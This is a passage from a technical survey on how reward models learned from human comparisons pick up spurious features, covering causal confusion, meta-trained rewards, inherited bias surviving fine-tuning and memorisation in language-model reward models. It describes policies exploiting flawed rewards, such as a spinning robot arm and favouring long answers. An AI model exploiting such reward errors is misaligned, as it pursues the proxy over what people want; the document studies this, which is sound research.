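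Held-out accuracy was somewhat informative in Reacher, where removing the irrelevant inputs raised it slightly. But an engineer who sees 96.6% cannot tell whether the remaining errors come from a dangerous bonus for speed or from pairs that are nearly tied. Across their experiments, Tien and colleagues found no strong relation between accuracy and policy quality. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%.

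Chen and colleagues saw similar failures in their simulated grids. In one task, the agent had to carry the glass of water across a row of lava to reach its goal. Ordinary reward learning gave an average true return of 8.7 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 12.8. The returns varied so much because the reward model learned the spurious goal in only some of the runs. Chen and colleagues also propose a way to choose more informative comparisons from existing recordings.

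Other control experiments give mixed results. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that more accurate reward models generally led to better policies in four simulated tasks. One was HalfCheetah, where Tien and colleagues also found little confusion once they had enough data. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compared several methods on 12 tasks in which policies learned from fixed recordings. The reward models differed markedly in how well they predicted preferences, but the resulting policies performed about equally well. Accuracy seems to be a better guide to policy performance in some tasks than in others, and an engineer can't tell from accuracy which kind of task they have.

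For language models, more accurate reward models tend to yield better policies, but the correlation is loose. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models from the same starting model, flipping a different share of the labels for each. They treated each in turn as the true reward and measured how well the other models' accuracy predicted the quality of policies optimised for them. The rank correlation was 0.75 when the policy picked the highest-scoring of several responses, and 0.61 with a reinforcement-learning algorithm.

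Shang and colleagues tested a more varied set of 13 reward models on four language models and found correlations below 0.4 between reward model accuracy and policy quality, some negative. Wen and colleagues may have found higher correlations because they made their reward models by flipping labels, which can lower accuracy and policy quality together. Neither experiment isolates spurious features, and a low correlation can have other causes. Shang and colleagues also show that some reward errors speed up learning of the true goal.

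*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that benchmark accuracy can mislead when the benchmark's answers differ from those the policy writes. When Wen and colleagues instead sampled the test answers from the model about to be trained, the correlation for reinforcement learning rose only from 0.61 to 0.65, and the correlation for picking the best response fell from 0.75 to 0.64. This is probably because a model's answers before training are a poor sample of what it will write afterwards.

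Accuracy can reveal a bad reward if the test includes the right behaviour. *Position* (2026), which argues that robot reward models need more data on failures, compared the models' rankings of robot attempts with people's rankings. In tasks involving tools, the models agreed with people on only 52% to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

Tien and colleagues also tried collecting comparisons from the new policy as it trained. In each of 50 rounds, they recorded ten attempts by the latest policy, compared them with one another and with the old recordings, and trained the reward model further. Test error stayed very low, but the policies still performed poorly. The trial was preliminary and added only a few recordings at a time to the training data of an already causally confused reward model, so it doesn't rule out success with more new data or with a reward model trained from scratch.

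## How training across tasks stores a spurious feature

The spurious features that Tien and colleagues found came from comparisons on the task itself. Training across tasks could put one into the reward before anyone has compared two options on the new task. The argument for this has five premises:

1. Meta-training keeps whatever speeds up adaptation on the training tasks.
2. A feature that accompanies preference in all of those tasks speeds up adaptation.
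3. The query sets contain the same correlation, so the outer update does not penalise the feature.
4. A few comparisons on the new task may not vary the feature, and adaptation then leaves its weight alone.
5. Optimising a policy on the adapted reward pushes the feature to extremes.

A small example shows how these fit together. The evidence from real systems is less complete because most of it comes from experiments designed for other purposes.

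### A linear example

Suppose a reward has two features, success ($c$) and the slowness of the robot's arm ($s$):

$$r = w_c\,c + w_s\,s.$$

In every training task, people value a unit of success at 2 and don't care about speed. But an option that is 1 better on success is always 1 higher on slowness too, so the predicted preference depends only on the sum of the two features' weights, $w_c + w_s$. The loss is lowest when this sum is 2, so the correct weights, (2, 0), fit the training comparisons no better than (1, 1) or (0, 2).

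Which of these the model learns depends on where it starts. Write $d$ for the preferred option's features minus the other option's. One gradient step on the Bradley-Terry loss changes the weights $w$ to

$$w + \alpha\,\big(1 - \sigma(w\cdot d)\big)\,d.$$

In the training tasks, $d$ is always a multiple of (1, 1), so every step changes both weights by the same amount, and training from (0, 0) ends at (1, 1). MAML's inner and outer updates move along the same line, so MAML ends there too. Training from (0.4, 0) would end at (1.2, 0.8), because training on these tasks doesn't change the difference between the weights.

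In the new task, people again care only about success. The model compares two options, one of which is 1 higher on success and 2 lower on slowness than the other. With weights of (1, 1), the difference in score is $1 \times 1 + 1 \times (-2) = -1$. The model therefore gives the better option only a 27% chance of winning and wrongly ranks it second.

Suppose the model now adapts with a step size of 0.5, taking one step per comparison, and the person always picks the more successful option. If the options in each new comparison differ only in success, $d$ is (1, 0), and the first step adds $0.5 \times (1 - 0.731) = 0.134$ to $w_c$ and nothing to $w_s$. If the more successful option is also the faster one, $d$ is (1, −1). The two weights then cancel, so the model gives each option a 50% chance of being picked, and the first step adds 0.25 to $w_c$ and subtracts 0.25 from $w_s$. The table continues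 the calculation, with the judged difference equal to $w_c - 2w_s$.

| Comparisons so far | Weights, $d$ = (1, 0) | Judged difference | Weights, $d$ = (1, −1) | Judged difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | −1 | (1, 1) | −1 |
| 1 | (1.134, 1) | −0.866 | (1.250, 0.750) | −0.250 |
| 2 | (1.256, 1) | −0.744 | (1.439, 0.561) | +0.316 |
| 5 | (1.562, 1) | −0.438 | (1.802, 0.198) | +1.407 |
| 10 | (1.942, 1) | −0.058 | (2.132, −0.132) | +2.395 |
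| 11 | (2.005, 1) | +0.005 | (2.179, −0.179) | +2.536 |

Correcting the judgement takes eleven steps with comparisons that vary only success, but two with comparisons that set success against slowness. This is partly because the model starts out more wrong about the second kind, so its corrections are larger, and partly because each of those corrections changes both weights. Moving both by 0.1 shifts the judged difference by 0.3, compared with 0.1 if only $w_c$ moves.

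The eleven comparisons correct very little, because the weight on slowness is still 1. If the better option were 3 lower on slowness, it would take 38 comparisons before the model rated it higher, and if it were 4 lower, 109. These counts also assume that the person never makes a mistake. Someone whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry model would pick the more successful option 88% of the time. With enough such answers, $w_c$ settles near 2, so the judged difference stays close to zero however many more comparisons the person makes.

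The same imperfect person would do much better with comparisons of the other kind. Their answers bring $w_c - w_s$ to about 2. The sum of the weights stays at 2, so the weights end up close to the correct values, (2, 0). If the person never errs, the weight on slowness falls below zero after eight comparisons, and the model begins to penalise slow movement. The new comparisons cause this error, so it isn't inherited from earlier training.

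### What meta-training keeps

Xu and colleagues measured how much adaptation improves a meta-trained reward in simulated houses, where an agent had to walk to an object or carry it to another room. The reward led to success in 20.7% of new tasks before adaptation and 77.3% after adaptation on five demonstrations.

The argument that meta-training stores a spurious feature requires that feature to go along with preference in all the training tasks, or nearly all. If slowness mattered in some tasks and not in others, a single fixed weight would do badly on some of the query sets. We would then expect the outer update to favour a starting point that allows quick learning, where a few comparisons could move the weight either way. But if slowness goes along with preference in every training task, keeping the weight easy to change has no benefit.

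In the linear example, such a feature speeds up learning. When both weights start at 0, one comparison with $d$ = (1, 1) adds 0.25 to each weight and raises the predicted gap between the two options by 0.5. A model given only the success feature would raise it by 0.25.

Slowness is redundant if the model also has success as an input, because weights of (2, 0) on success and slowness predict every training comparison as well as (1, 1). Since the comparisons don't favor either set of weights, the way features are measured can affect how much weight meta-training gives slowness. Suppose slowness changes by 3 units whenever success changes by 1. Gradient descent from zero then moves along (1, 3) and ends at (0.2, 0.6). Slowness now contributes 1.8 of the 2 units that separate the options, although it is just as irrelevant as before. In a neural network, the feature that is easier to compute may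 gain a similar advantage.

A stronger reply is that no real correlation is perfect. If success goes with less slowness in even a few training comparisons, only (2, 0) minimises the average loss. But training can take a long time to get there. Suppose one comparison in a hundred has $d$ = (1, −1) and the rest have $d$ = (1, 1). With squared error, the loss curves 99 times more steeply along the direction in which both weights rise together than along the direction that separates them. Training therefore brings the sum of the weights to 2 quickly, but corrects the split between them slowly.

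Lin and colleagues avoid this problem by assumption in their theory of meta-trained rewards. They prove that, for a linear reward, MAML gets close to the best possible initialisation. The proof requires a constant $\nu > 0$ such that, in every task,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[d\,d^{\top}\big] \succeq \nu I,$$

which means that the comparisons vary the features in every direction by at least a minimum amount. When $d$ is always (1, 1), this matrix has eigenvalues 2 and 0, so no positive $\nu$ exists. As $\nu$ approaches zero, the bound on MAML's distance from the best initialisation grows without limit. The theorem is still useful for an engineer who can check the condition, at least for new tasks from the training distribution.

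### Whether the query sets can catch the error

The outer update can only penalise slowness on comparisons where slowness leads to a wrong prediction. Cai and colleagues use 10% of each user's training data as the support set and the other 90% as the query set. Because both sets come from the same user, this split does not counter a feature that accompanies that user's preferences throughout the data.

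Experiments by Xu and colleagues show one way to make query sets differ more from support sets. In their simulated world, seen from above, an agent walks to one object while avoiding two others. They chose the three objects at random from a hundred, which allows 161,700 combinations. After adapting the reward to demonstrations in one world, they tested it in another with the same objects in new places. A reward that only favoured the top left corner would fail this test, and query sets built the same way would penalise it during meta-training.

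Rearranging the objects works well for features that it changes, such as position, but doesn't protect against features that it leaves the same. For example, the agent in these tasks also preferred dirt paths to grass. If every training task shares that preference, moving the objects will not show whether the next person cares about grass. An engineer has to suspect a feature before building query sets that vary it.

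A few unusual training tasks could also expose the error. If most users like long answers and some don't, a reward that favours length will have a high query loss on the second group. Cai and colleagues give extra weight to hard-to-learn users, which could therefore help. On PRISM, a dataset of people's preferences between chatbot replies, this weighting raised accuracy for the worst-served tenth of new users from 37.2% to 37.9%, still below the 50% that guessing would give.

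A reward that applied the majority's tastes to people with opposite ones would have an accuracy below 50% for them. But an accuracy that low is weak evidence of this, because PRISM users have only about six conversations each, half of them for testing, so some users will land in the bottom tenth by chance. Whatever the cause, the extra weight changed little for these users.

### Whether the new comparisons correct it

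Some systems can barely change an inherited feature, even with ideal comparisons. Cai and colleagues' system, for example, adapts only the weights on its two base functions, in one step. If both functions mix success and slowness in the same proportion, any weighted sum of them does too, so removing slowness also removes success. If the proportions differ, some pair of weights removes slowness, but one step from the shared starting point may not reach it.

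The accuracy figures suggest that adapting to each user changes little overall. An ordinary reward model, which scores responses the same way for everyone, predicted 64.2% of new users' choices on PRISM. The meta-trained model reached 64.9% or 65.2%, depending on which pretrained model supplied its inputs. Most of what the meta-trained model uses to predict a new user's choices therefore seems to be common to all users. That shared part may be sound, but the user's own answers would do little to correct any spurious feature in it.

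The best objection to the premise about new comparisons is that an engineer can choose them. Hejna and Sadigh train several reward models and ask the person to compare the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differ most. Suppose two models start from different random weights and end at (1.3, 0.7) and (0.7, 1.3). When $d$ is (1, 1), both give the better option an 88% chance. When $d$ is (1, −1), one gives the better option 65% and the other gives it 35%, so the system would select the kind of pair that corrects the weights fastest.

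This works only if the models disagree. If they all have weights of (1, 1), they make the same mistake about slowness and their disagreement is zero. The system also needs clips in which speed varies, but a robot learning from a reward that favours slowness may produce mostly slow ones. The person would then have few chances to show that speed doesn't matter.

A more practical objection is that meta-trained rewards often work. Hejna and Sadigh solved almost all of their six new tasks with a twentieth of the comparisons an earlier method used. Lin and colleagues report win rates up to 33.4% higher than those of ordinary methods, with 100 comparisons in the target language. They also adapted chatbots to French after meta-training on three groups of four languages. The group closest to French had no clear advantage, and the best average came from Vietnamese, Indonesian, Arabic and Hindi. If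 the chatbots had inherited habits specific to their training languages, the distant groups should have done worse.

These results are evidence against the idea that inherited features usually ruin the new task. They are less informative about features shared by all the training tasks, which are the kind the argument concerns. Lin and colleagues measured win rates using reward models trained on the full preference dataset as judges. If the preferred answers in that dataset tend to be longer in every language, the judges would also score long answers higher, and a chatbot that inherited the habit of writing them would appear to have improved.

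The last premise is that optimisation makes a wrongly rewarded feature extreme, as happened with Tien and colleagues' spinning arm. Chatbot training commonly limits this effect with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_0$. Lin and colleagues' training objective includes such a penalty, with strength $\beta$. The best policy under that objective produces each answer $y$ with probability proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. If two answers are equally good but one is a unit higher on a feature with weight 1 in the reward, optimisation multiplies the odds in its favour by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 when $\beta$ is 1 and about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1. A strong enough penalty can therefore limit the effect of an inherited feature, but it also limits what the policy learns from the correct part of the reward.

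### Task confounders in image classification

The spurious feature so far has been irrelevant to every task. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Hacking Task Confounder in Meta-Learning*, consider features that are relevant to one task but not another, like the grasp on the door handle. Their main analysis and experiments are about image classification and don't involve rewards or comparisons.

Wang and colleagues draw a causal diagram of two tasks, $i$ and $j$, with labels $Y_i$ and $Y_j$. Arrows run from each label to its task's factors, such as colours and shapes, and from those factors to the task's images. The factors in $A^i$ belong only to task $i$, those in $A^j$ only to task $j$, and those in $B^{i,j}$ to both. No arrow connects $A^j$ to $Y_i$. A classifier infers the factors from the images, then the labels from the factors. Because one model learns both tasks, it has to represent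 all three groups of factors, and it may then use $A^j$ to predict $Y_i$. Wang and colleagues call these spurious links task confounders and propose MetaCRL, which tries to match each task with its own factors.

Their theorem covers two yes-or-no tasks with no shared factors. Each label is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and each factor follows a bell curve centred on its label times a constant $\mu$, with variance $\sigma^2$. Let $p$ be the probability that the two labels agree. With one factor per task, write $u = \mu_i A^i/\sigma_i^2$ and $v = \mu_j A^j/\sigma_j^2$ for the evidence that each factor provides. Bayes' rule then gives the log odds that $Y_i$ is 1:

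$$2u + \ln\frac{p\,e^{v} + (1-p)\,e^{-v}}{p\,e^{-v} + (1-p)\,e^{v}}.$$

If the labels always agree ($p = 1$), the second term is $2v$, and the best classifier for task $i$ relies on the other task's factor as much as its own. If $p$ is 0.5, the fraction equals 1, so its logarithm is zero and the other factor drops out. For values in between, the other factor still matters, but its weight varies with $v$. At $p = 0.9$, it adds 1.42 when $v$ is 1 and never more than 2.20. Wang and colleagues work out only the cases $p = 0.5$ and $p = 1$.

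The theorem's wording is misleading. It states that the best classifier uses the other task's factors if the "correlation" between the labels is not 0.5, but the proof shows that this number is $p$, the probability that the labels agree. Two fair coins agree half the time, so $p = 0.5$ means that the labels are unrelated, and the usual correlation coefficient, $2p - 1$, is zero. A coefficient of 0.5 would correspond to $p = 0.75$, where the classifier does use the other factor. Yet the proof describes the tasks as correlated at $p = 0.5$ and, just after deriving a weight of zero for the other factor, concludes that the weight is non-zero.

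*Improving Multi-Task Generalization via Regularizing Spurious Correlation* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gives an earlier version of the theorem that states this correctly. The paper treats small datasets separately. On these, a trained classifier gives unrelated factors some weight because it fits noise, which is ordinary overfitting and does not depend on any link between the tasks.

Hu and colleagues tested the idea on images containing two handwritten digits side by side, with one task for each digit. Certain pairs of digits appeared together in training, and none of those pairs appeared in the test. They measured how much of each classifier's sensitivity came from the wrong digit. The share was 26.1% for models trained on one task and 32.8% for models trained on both. Test accuracy fell from 87.4% to 84.6%, although training accuracy rose slightly. Joint training increased the reliance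 on the wrong digit, but most of that reliance was also present in models trained on one task.

Every image in Hu and colleagues' data has a label for both tasks, so we can measure how often the labels agree. Tasks in meta-learning usually have separate images. A photograph from a task about dogs and wolves has no label in a task about cups and bowls, so it is unclear what $p$ would mean for the pair. The theorem also describes a single classifier for both tasks, without the adaptation step that is central to MAML. It is therefore better evidence about joint training than about meta-training.

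### The transfer ratio

Wang and colleagues did run experiments on meta-training. They drew 400 tasks from miniImageNet, a standard collection of small classification problems, and used 300 for training and 100 for testing. Partway through MAML training, they took the current model and measured how learning a training task $i$ affected a test task $j$. One copy of the model adapted to $i$'s support set and then to $j$'s. Another adapted only to $j$'s. The transfer ratio compares their losses on $j$'s query set:

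$$R_{i,j} = \frac{\text{loss after adapting to } i \text{ and then } j}{\text{loss after adapting to } j \text{ alone}}.$$

A ratio below 1 means that learning task $i$ helped, and a ratio above 1 means that it hurt. The ratios improved as training went on, but some stayed above 1. Wang and colleagues also found harmful pairs with three other meta-learning methods. When they trained on mixed groups of helpful and harmful tasks, using miniImageNet, handwritten characters and simple curves, the harm did not cancel out.

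The ratio shows that one task can interfere with another, but not that spurious features are responsible. Learning task $i$ could also overwrite something useful for $j$, or move the parameters too far for a few steps to bring them back. With so few images per task, some ratios would exceed 1 by chance even if learning $i$ made no difference on average. Both copies also start from a meta-trained model, so the ratio measures the effect of one extra task, not whether meta-training as a whole helped or hurt.

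### From image labels to preferences

Part of this analysis applies to rewards with little change. A reward model trained on many tasks has to represent the features needed for each one, so a feature needed for one task is available in all the others.

The theorem applies to preferences only under an extra condition, because causation runs in the opposite direction. In the image diagram, the label causes the factors. For example, a picture has a loop because it shows a 9. Each factor is therefore a noisy sign of the label, and a second factor adds information. In a comparison, the features cause the person's choice. If the choice depends only on success and the model can observe success exactly, the best predictor gives slowness a weight of zero, however closely slowness and success are correlated.

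The extra condition is that the model observes the causal feature imperfectly, which is likely when it has to infer success from raw video. For example, suppose success and slowness each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and the model measures slowness exactly but measures success with random error of variance 0.5. The linear predictor of true success with the lowest mean squared error then gives a weight of 0.28 to measured success and 0.65 to slowness. The spurious feature improves predictions on the training tasks, so more training data of the same kind would confirm its weight. In the earlier example with weights of (1, 1), the training data merely didn't rule slowness out.

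The transfer ratio is easy to adapt to reward models by replacing the classification loss with the Bradley-Terry loss. But if training on task $i$ makes the model favour slow clips, and slow clips also tend to win in task $j$'s query set, the ratio drops below 1 and the spurious feature looks like helpful transfer.

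## Whether inherited features survive training on the new task

Training on a new task removes an inherited feature in some experiments but not in others. The result depends largely on whether the new data vary the feature and on how much of the model can change. None of these experiments used a meta-trained reward. Most of the earlier experiments tested image classifiers, and the 2026 experiments tested ordinary reward models built on general language models.

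### Why clean data may not be enough

Leaving a spurious feature out of the new data does not always remove it from the model. *LEVI* (Roh, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a lemma that shows this for fine-tuning, which is further training of a model that has already learned from other data. It credits the lemma to *Eliminating Spurious Correlations from Pre-trained Models via Data Mixing* (Xue, Yang and colleagues, 2023). Suppose a linear model has a spurious input $x_1$ and a useful input $x_2$, with non-zero weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ from its earlier training. If $x_1 = 0$ in every fine-tuning example, $w_1$ will still be non-zero afterwards.

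Each gradient step changes $w_1$ in proportion to $x_1$, so when $x_1$ is zero the weight doesn't move, however large the model's error. In the linear example, the weight on slowness stayed at 1 for the same reason when the new comparisons varied only success.

Xue and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that has learned to recognise cigarette lighters by their flames. Deleting every flame from the new photographs leaves no examples that would train the classifier to stop associating flames with lighters. They instead propose blending pictures of lit lighters into pictures of other objects, so that a flame no longer predicts any one class.

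The lemma assumes that the model is linear, the spurious feature has an input of its own, that input never varies, and training only follows the gradient from the old weights. A penalty on large weights, which Xue and colleagues include in their analysis of a related case, would break the last assumption. The solution with the lowest penalised loss has $w_1 = 0$, since a nonzero $w_1$ adds to the penalty without reducing the rest of the loss. But fine-tuning may stop long before $w_1$ reaches zero. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a typical penalty setting of 0.01, 10,000 steps would shrink $w_1$ by only 0.1%.

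The lemma's other assumptions don't hold for neural networks, because their layers compute many features together. Training on useful features can therefore also weaken or strengthen a spurious one, so the lemma's exact conclusion fails. But the new data still contain nothing that would specifically push the spurious feature's effect towards zero.

Longer training can remove most of the weight on an inherited feature that rarely varies in the new comparisons, but it doesn't help if the feature never varies. Suppose the feature differs by one unit in a share $\rho$ of the comparisons, independently of everything else, and people don't care about it. With squared error, each step of size $\alpha$ on the whole dataset multiplies the inherited weight by $1 - \alpha\rho$. If $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the feature varies in every comparison, 50 steps leave 0.5% of the weight. If it varies in a tenth of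 them, 50 steps leave 61% and 500 steps leave 0.7%.

*When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) gives a more general version of the argument. Each gradient step on a linear model moves the weights along the input vectors in the new data. The weights therefore can't change in any direction perpendicular to all of those vectors, and such directions must exist if there are fewer examples than input features. If a reward is a weighted sum of 2,000 features, for example, training on 100 comparisons can change its weights in at most 100 independent directions, which leaves them unchanged in at least 1,900 others. Many of these unchanged directions may be harmless because the options in the new task hardly differ along them, but a policy trained on the reward could later produce options that do.

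Roh and colleagues also infer from the lemma that if the new data have a spurious feature of their own, the fine-tuned model can end up relying on both that feature and the inherited one. In their example, a classifier learns from the new pictures that ducks are white, while still using the background.

Roh and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model to predict star ratings for books on Amazon and tested it on seven other kinds of product. On those products, its typical error was 2.03 stars, compared with 1.49 for the same network trained from random weights. The fine-tuned model was slightly better on books, at 1.39 against 1.41, and in a similar test on unfamiliar film genres. The product result fits the idea that the old features did harm, but Roh and colleagues did not identify which features were responsible.

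### Two studies of image classifiers

To test whether a planted feature survives fine-tuning, Salman and colleagues added a small yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and trained a classifier on the result. They then fine-tuned it on other image collections that contained no yellow squares. Finally, they added the square to pictures that the fine-tuned classifier labelled correctly and counted how often this caused an error. Across a range of new tasks, the square caused more errors when the original training data had included it.

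Adding the square to more of the dog pictures made the original classifier more sensitive to it. After fine-tuning, sensitivity no longer increased with the share of marked pictures, and even a small share was enough for the effect to carry over. How strongly a model relies on a feature before fine-tuning may therefore be a poor predictor of how strongly it relies on that feature afterward.

They also tested features that occur naturally. In one experiment, people appeared in every training picture of a dog and in none of a cat. In another, the face dataset over-represented older men and younger women, so the classifier learned to use gender to judge age. The table shows the results of fine-tuning either the last layer alone or the whole network.

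| Inherited feature | New data | Last layer only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square | No squares | Persisted | Persisted, but less |
| Yellow square | Squares spread evenly over the classes | Persisted in part | Removed |
| People as a sign of a dog | No people | Persisted | Persisted |
| Gender as a sign of age | Women only, half of them young | Persisted | Persisted |

A variant of the last experiment added men to the new data, with equal numbers of young and old people of each gender. Training only the final layer on this data did not remove the bias.

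Salman and colleagues then looked for biases that nobody had introduced or amplified. An ordinary ImageNet classifier associates round yellow shapes with tennis balls and a chain-like pattern with fences. They fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures that has neither class, and overlaid these shapes and patterns on the test pictures. The overlays still shifted the fine-tuned classifier's predictions towards some of CIFAR-10's classes, while a classifier trained only on CIFAR-10 spread its predictions almost evenly.

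A year later, Wang and Russakovsky reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (2023). They trained one network to tell men from women in photographs of celebrities, and three control networks to recognise hats, fringes or chubby faces. They then fine-tuned every layer of each network on 1,024 pictures for each of 11 other attributes, and compared how often it wrongly reported each attribute in women and in men. The network trained on gender had a larger gap than every control for four attributes (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes). For the other seven, it was no more biased than the controls.

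Inheritance was more likely when the attribute was strongly correlated with gender in the new data and when it was harder to see than gender. More training data reduced inheritance. The gender network and a control had about the same gap after about 512 pictures for earrings, but needed about 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

Changing the make-up of the new data reduced inherited bias faster than adding more data did. In one test, Wang and Russakovsky took a network that had first learned from unlabelled images and fine-tuned it on data in which women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes. It wrongly reported eye bags 46 percentage points more often in men than in women. They then raised that share without changing the test data. With 30% women, the gap fell to 27 points, and the classifier was as good as before at ranking people with eye bags above people without them. With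 40%, the gap fell to 5 points, but the chance of ranking such a pair correctly fell from 88% to 85%. Reweighting the existing pictures instead of collecting new ones achieved part of the improvement.

These numbers don't show how much of the gap was inherited, because the fine-tuning data also linked eye bags with men. The intervention reduced the combined effect of both sources. To use it, Wang and Russakovsky had to suspect in advance that gender mattered and have gender labels for their pictures. With only 128 pictures, they needed larger changes.

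The supplement to *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (2023) reports an exception to the benefit of more data. On a heavily skewed set of everyday photographs, the difference between the gender network and a control grew as the number of fine-tuning pictures rose from 1,000 to 10,000. The paper attributes this to the correlation, which was so useful on this data that the network benefited from continuing to rely on it. An inherited feature can therefore survive when the new task's data support it, as well as when they contain no evidence about it.

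Wang and Russakovsky attribute their disagreement with Salman and colleagues to frozen layers. This explains some of the results, since fine-tuning the whole network did remove the yellow square's influence when squares appeared evenly across the classes. But people continued to affect the dog classifier even when every layer could change. In that case, the new data contained no people, so the classifier could not learn that a person can appear with a cat. The two studies are largely consistent if we consider both which layers were trainable and how varied the new data was.

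Both studies used convolutional networks, an older design for processing images, and neither used comparisons. They support the general mechanism, but their image counts can't be converted into numbers of human judgements.

### Reward models built on language models

The clearest evidence about rewards comes from Christian and colleagues, who trained Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models on the same comparisons and found that they kept different leanings. They first noticed the difference in ten publicly available reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma. They used 54 prompts asking for the best or worst thing in the world and recorded how each model ranked possible one-word answers. Some answers concerned agency (individual goals and achievement), such as "success", and others concerned communion (relationships with other people), such as "friends".

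For the best thing, the Llama-based models leaned more towards agency and the Gemma-based models more towards communion. The pattern reversed for the worst thing. On average, the ten top-scoring words for a Gemma-based model included five about communion and none about agency, compared with 3.67 and 2.33 for a Llama-based model. Both groups gave communion words high scores, so they differed in degree.

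The ten models also had different training data, which could have caused the difference. Christian and colleagues therefore checked the language models before any reward training and found the same pattern in their word probabilities. They also compared every available size of the two families up to 70 billion parameters. In all 21 pairings, the Llama model leaned towards "freedom" and the Gemma model towards "love", and the gap generally grew with size.

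To find out how much preference data would remove the gap between paired models, researchers trained further pairs of reward models on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons from one collection. The gap shrank with more data, and closing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Results from a separate collection of 77,000 comparisons fit this pattern, so the source of the data mattered little.

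The differences were more persistent in two other cases. A reward model built on Qwen, a third language model, favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one. The gap between it and the Llama-based model did not shrink during training on the 77,000 comparisons, and may have grown. The gap remained after training on 106,000. A pair of existing Llama and Gemma reward models also differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. However, their training included a term that preserves the language model's ability to write text, which may also have preserved its biases.

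A hundred thousand comparisons is a thousand times as many as Lin and colleagues use to adapt to a new language. If inherited features always took that much data to remove, adaptation from a few comparisons could never correct them, but the amount needed depends on what the comparisons contain. General-purpose collections probably include few pairs that differ only in that one answer praises freedom and the other praises love, so the lemma would lead us to expect slow correction from them. A few hundred comparisons aimed directly at this difference might do much more, as the changes in the eye-bag data did. Christian and colleagues did not try this, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the leaning persists despite contrary evidence or because the training data contains little of it.

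Christian and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. This may also have helped the leaning survive. The image experiments suggest that training all the weights could remove more of it, but Christian and colleagues did not compare the two methods.

A leaning towards agency or communion is not always a spurious feature, since some users may value freedom above love. Two reward models can also both be wrong even if the gap between them closes. Comparing them can reveal a spurious feature only if at least one of them started without it. If Llama and Gemma both started with a bias towards long answers, their reward models would treat length similarly throughout training, and the comparison would not reveal the bias. The same limitation applies to two meta-trained rewards whose training tasks all shared a spurious feature.

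### Memorising the exceptions

In the cases so far, the new data failed to correct a feature mainly because they contained too little evidence about it. A large network can also keep a feature despite comparisons that contradict it, by learning those comparisons as exceptions.

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured how much a reward model depends on having seen a particular comparison. Write $y^+$ for the answer a person chose and $y^-$ for the one they rejected. The memorisation score of the pair is

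$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(y^+ \succ y^-) \mid \text{pair in training}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[P(y^+ \succ y^-) \mid \text{pair held out}\big].$$

Suppose a short answer beat a long one. Models trained on this pair give the short answer a 90% chance of winning on average, and models trained without the pair give it 35%. The score is the difference, 0.55, which means the models get the pair right mostly because they trained on it. A pair with averages of 90% and 85% would score 0.05, since the models could predict the result from other comparisons. A pair that the models get wrong in both cases would also have a low score, so Verhoeven and colleagues examine the two averages separately as well.

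To estimate the averages, they trained the same reward model on 25 subsets of a dataset. Each pair was in 20 of the subsets and held out of the other five. They kept each user's comparisons together so that a model could not learn a held-out user's tastes from that user's other comparisons. They did this for PRISM (about 58,000 pairs), which Cai and colleagues also used, and for Community (about 137,000 pairs). They then labelled the answers for 84 features, such as politeness and refusal, and trained a small network to predict the averages from these labels and information about the users and chatbots.

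The strongest predictor in PRISM was which chatbot had written each answer. The reward models weren't given this information, but they could infer it from the writing styles of the 21 chatbots in the data. On unseen pairs, they did much worse when the answer from a usually preferred chatbot had lost. On training pairs, the drop was moderate. The models had apparently learned to favour certain chatbots' styles and memorised the training pairs where this led to the wrong answer.

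Style is a useful clue in PRISM because some of the chatbots write better answers than others. It may fail in a new task with different chatbots, and it does not help when one chatbot wrote both answers. That is always the case in Community, where the reward models picked up a different quirk of the dataset. They did poorly on unseen pairs from users with at most a secondary education, nearly all of whom had joined in a second round of recruitment.

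Length showed a similar pattern to chatbot style. The models predicted unseen pairs well when the longer or more complex answer had won, but had to memorise many of the pairs where it had lost. In PRISM, the pairs with the highest memorisation scores tended to have very short winning answers, some only one word long. The models also did well on unseen pairs where the chosen answer complied with the user's request, but badly where it refused.

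This matters for adaptation because a few new comparisons are easy to memorise. The model in the linear example had only two weights, so getting the comparisons right meant correcting those weights. A network with millions of adjustable parameters can fit the comparisons in many other ways. It could rank a fast success above a slow failure in ten training comparisons and still rank the slow failure higher in the next one. Accuracy on the comparisons used for adaptation is therefore poor evidence that an inherited feature has gone, and an engineer would need to test the model on pairs of the same kind that were not used in training.

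Verhoeven and colleagues did not test adaptation to a second task, and their results don't show whether the preference for length or compliance came from the language model or whether the reward models learned it from the preference data. The associations they found also don't establish causation. The feature labels and other information explained between 38% and 63% of the variation in the two averages, depending on the dataset and the average. Some of the remaining variation is noise, because each pair had only five held-out estimates.

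Mistaken judgements could also produce high memorisation scores. If a rater accidentally chose the worse of two answers, a model would have to memorise that pair, and its prediction without training on the pair would be a better guide to what people prefer. Some of the short winning answers may be such errors. In others, the user may have wanted only a single word, and only these cases are evidence against rewarding length.

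## Negative transfer: when earlier tasks make the new reward worse

Negative transfer occurs when earlier tasks make the new reward worse than it would have been without them. A reward model that wrongly favours long answers because of its earlier tasks may still be better than one trained without them, since those tasks can also teach it useful things.

The clearest cases of negative transfer come from models given ordinary pretraining on many tasks. In the same experiments, MAML-trained models mostly matched or beat models trained only on the new task. None of the experiments isolated a spurious feature, so they measure the total effect of the earlier tasks but not its causes.

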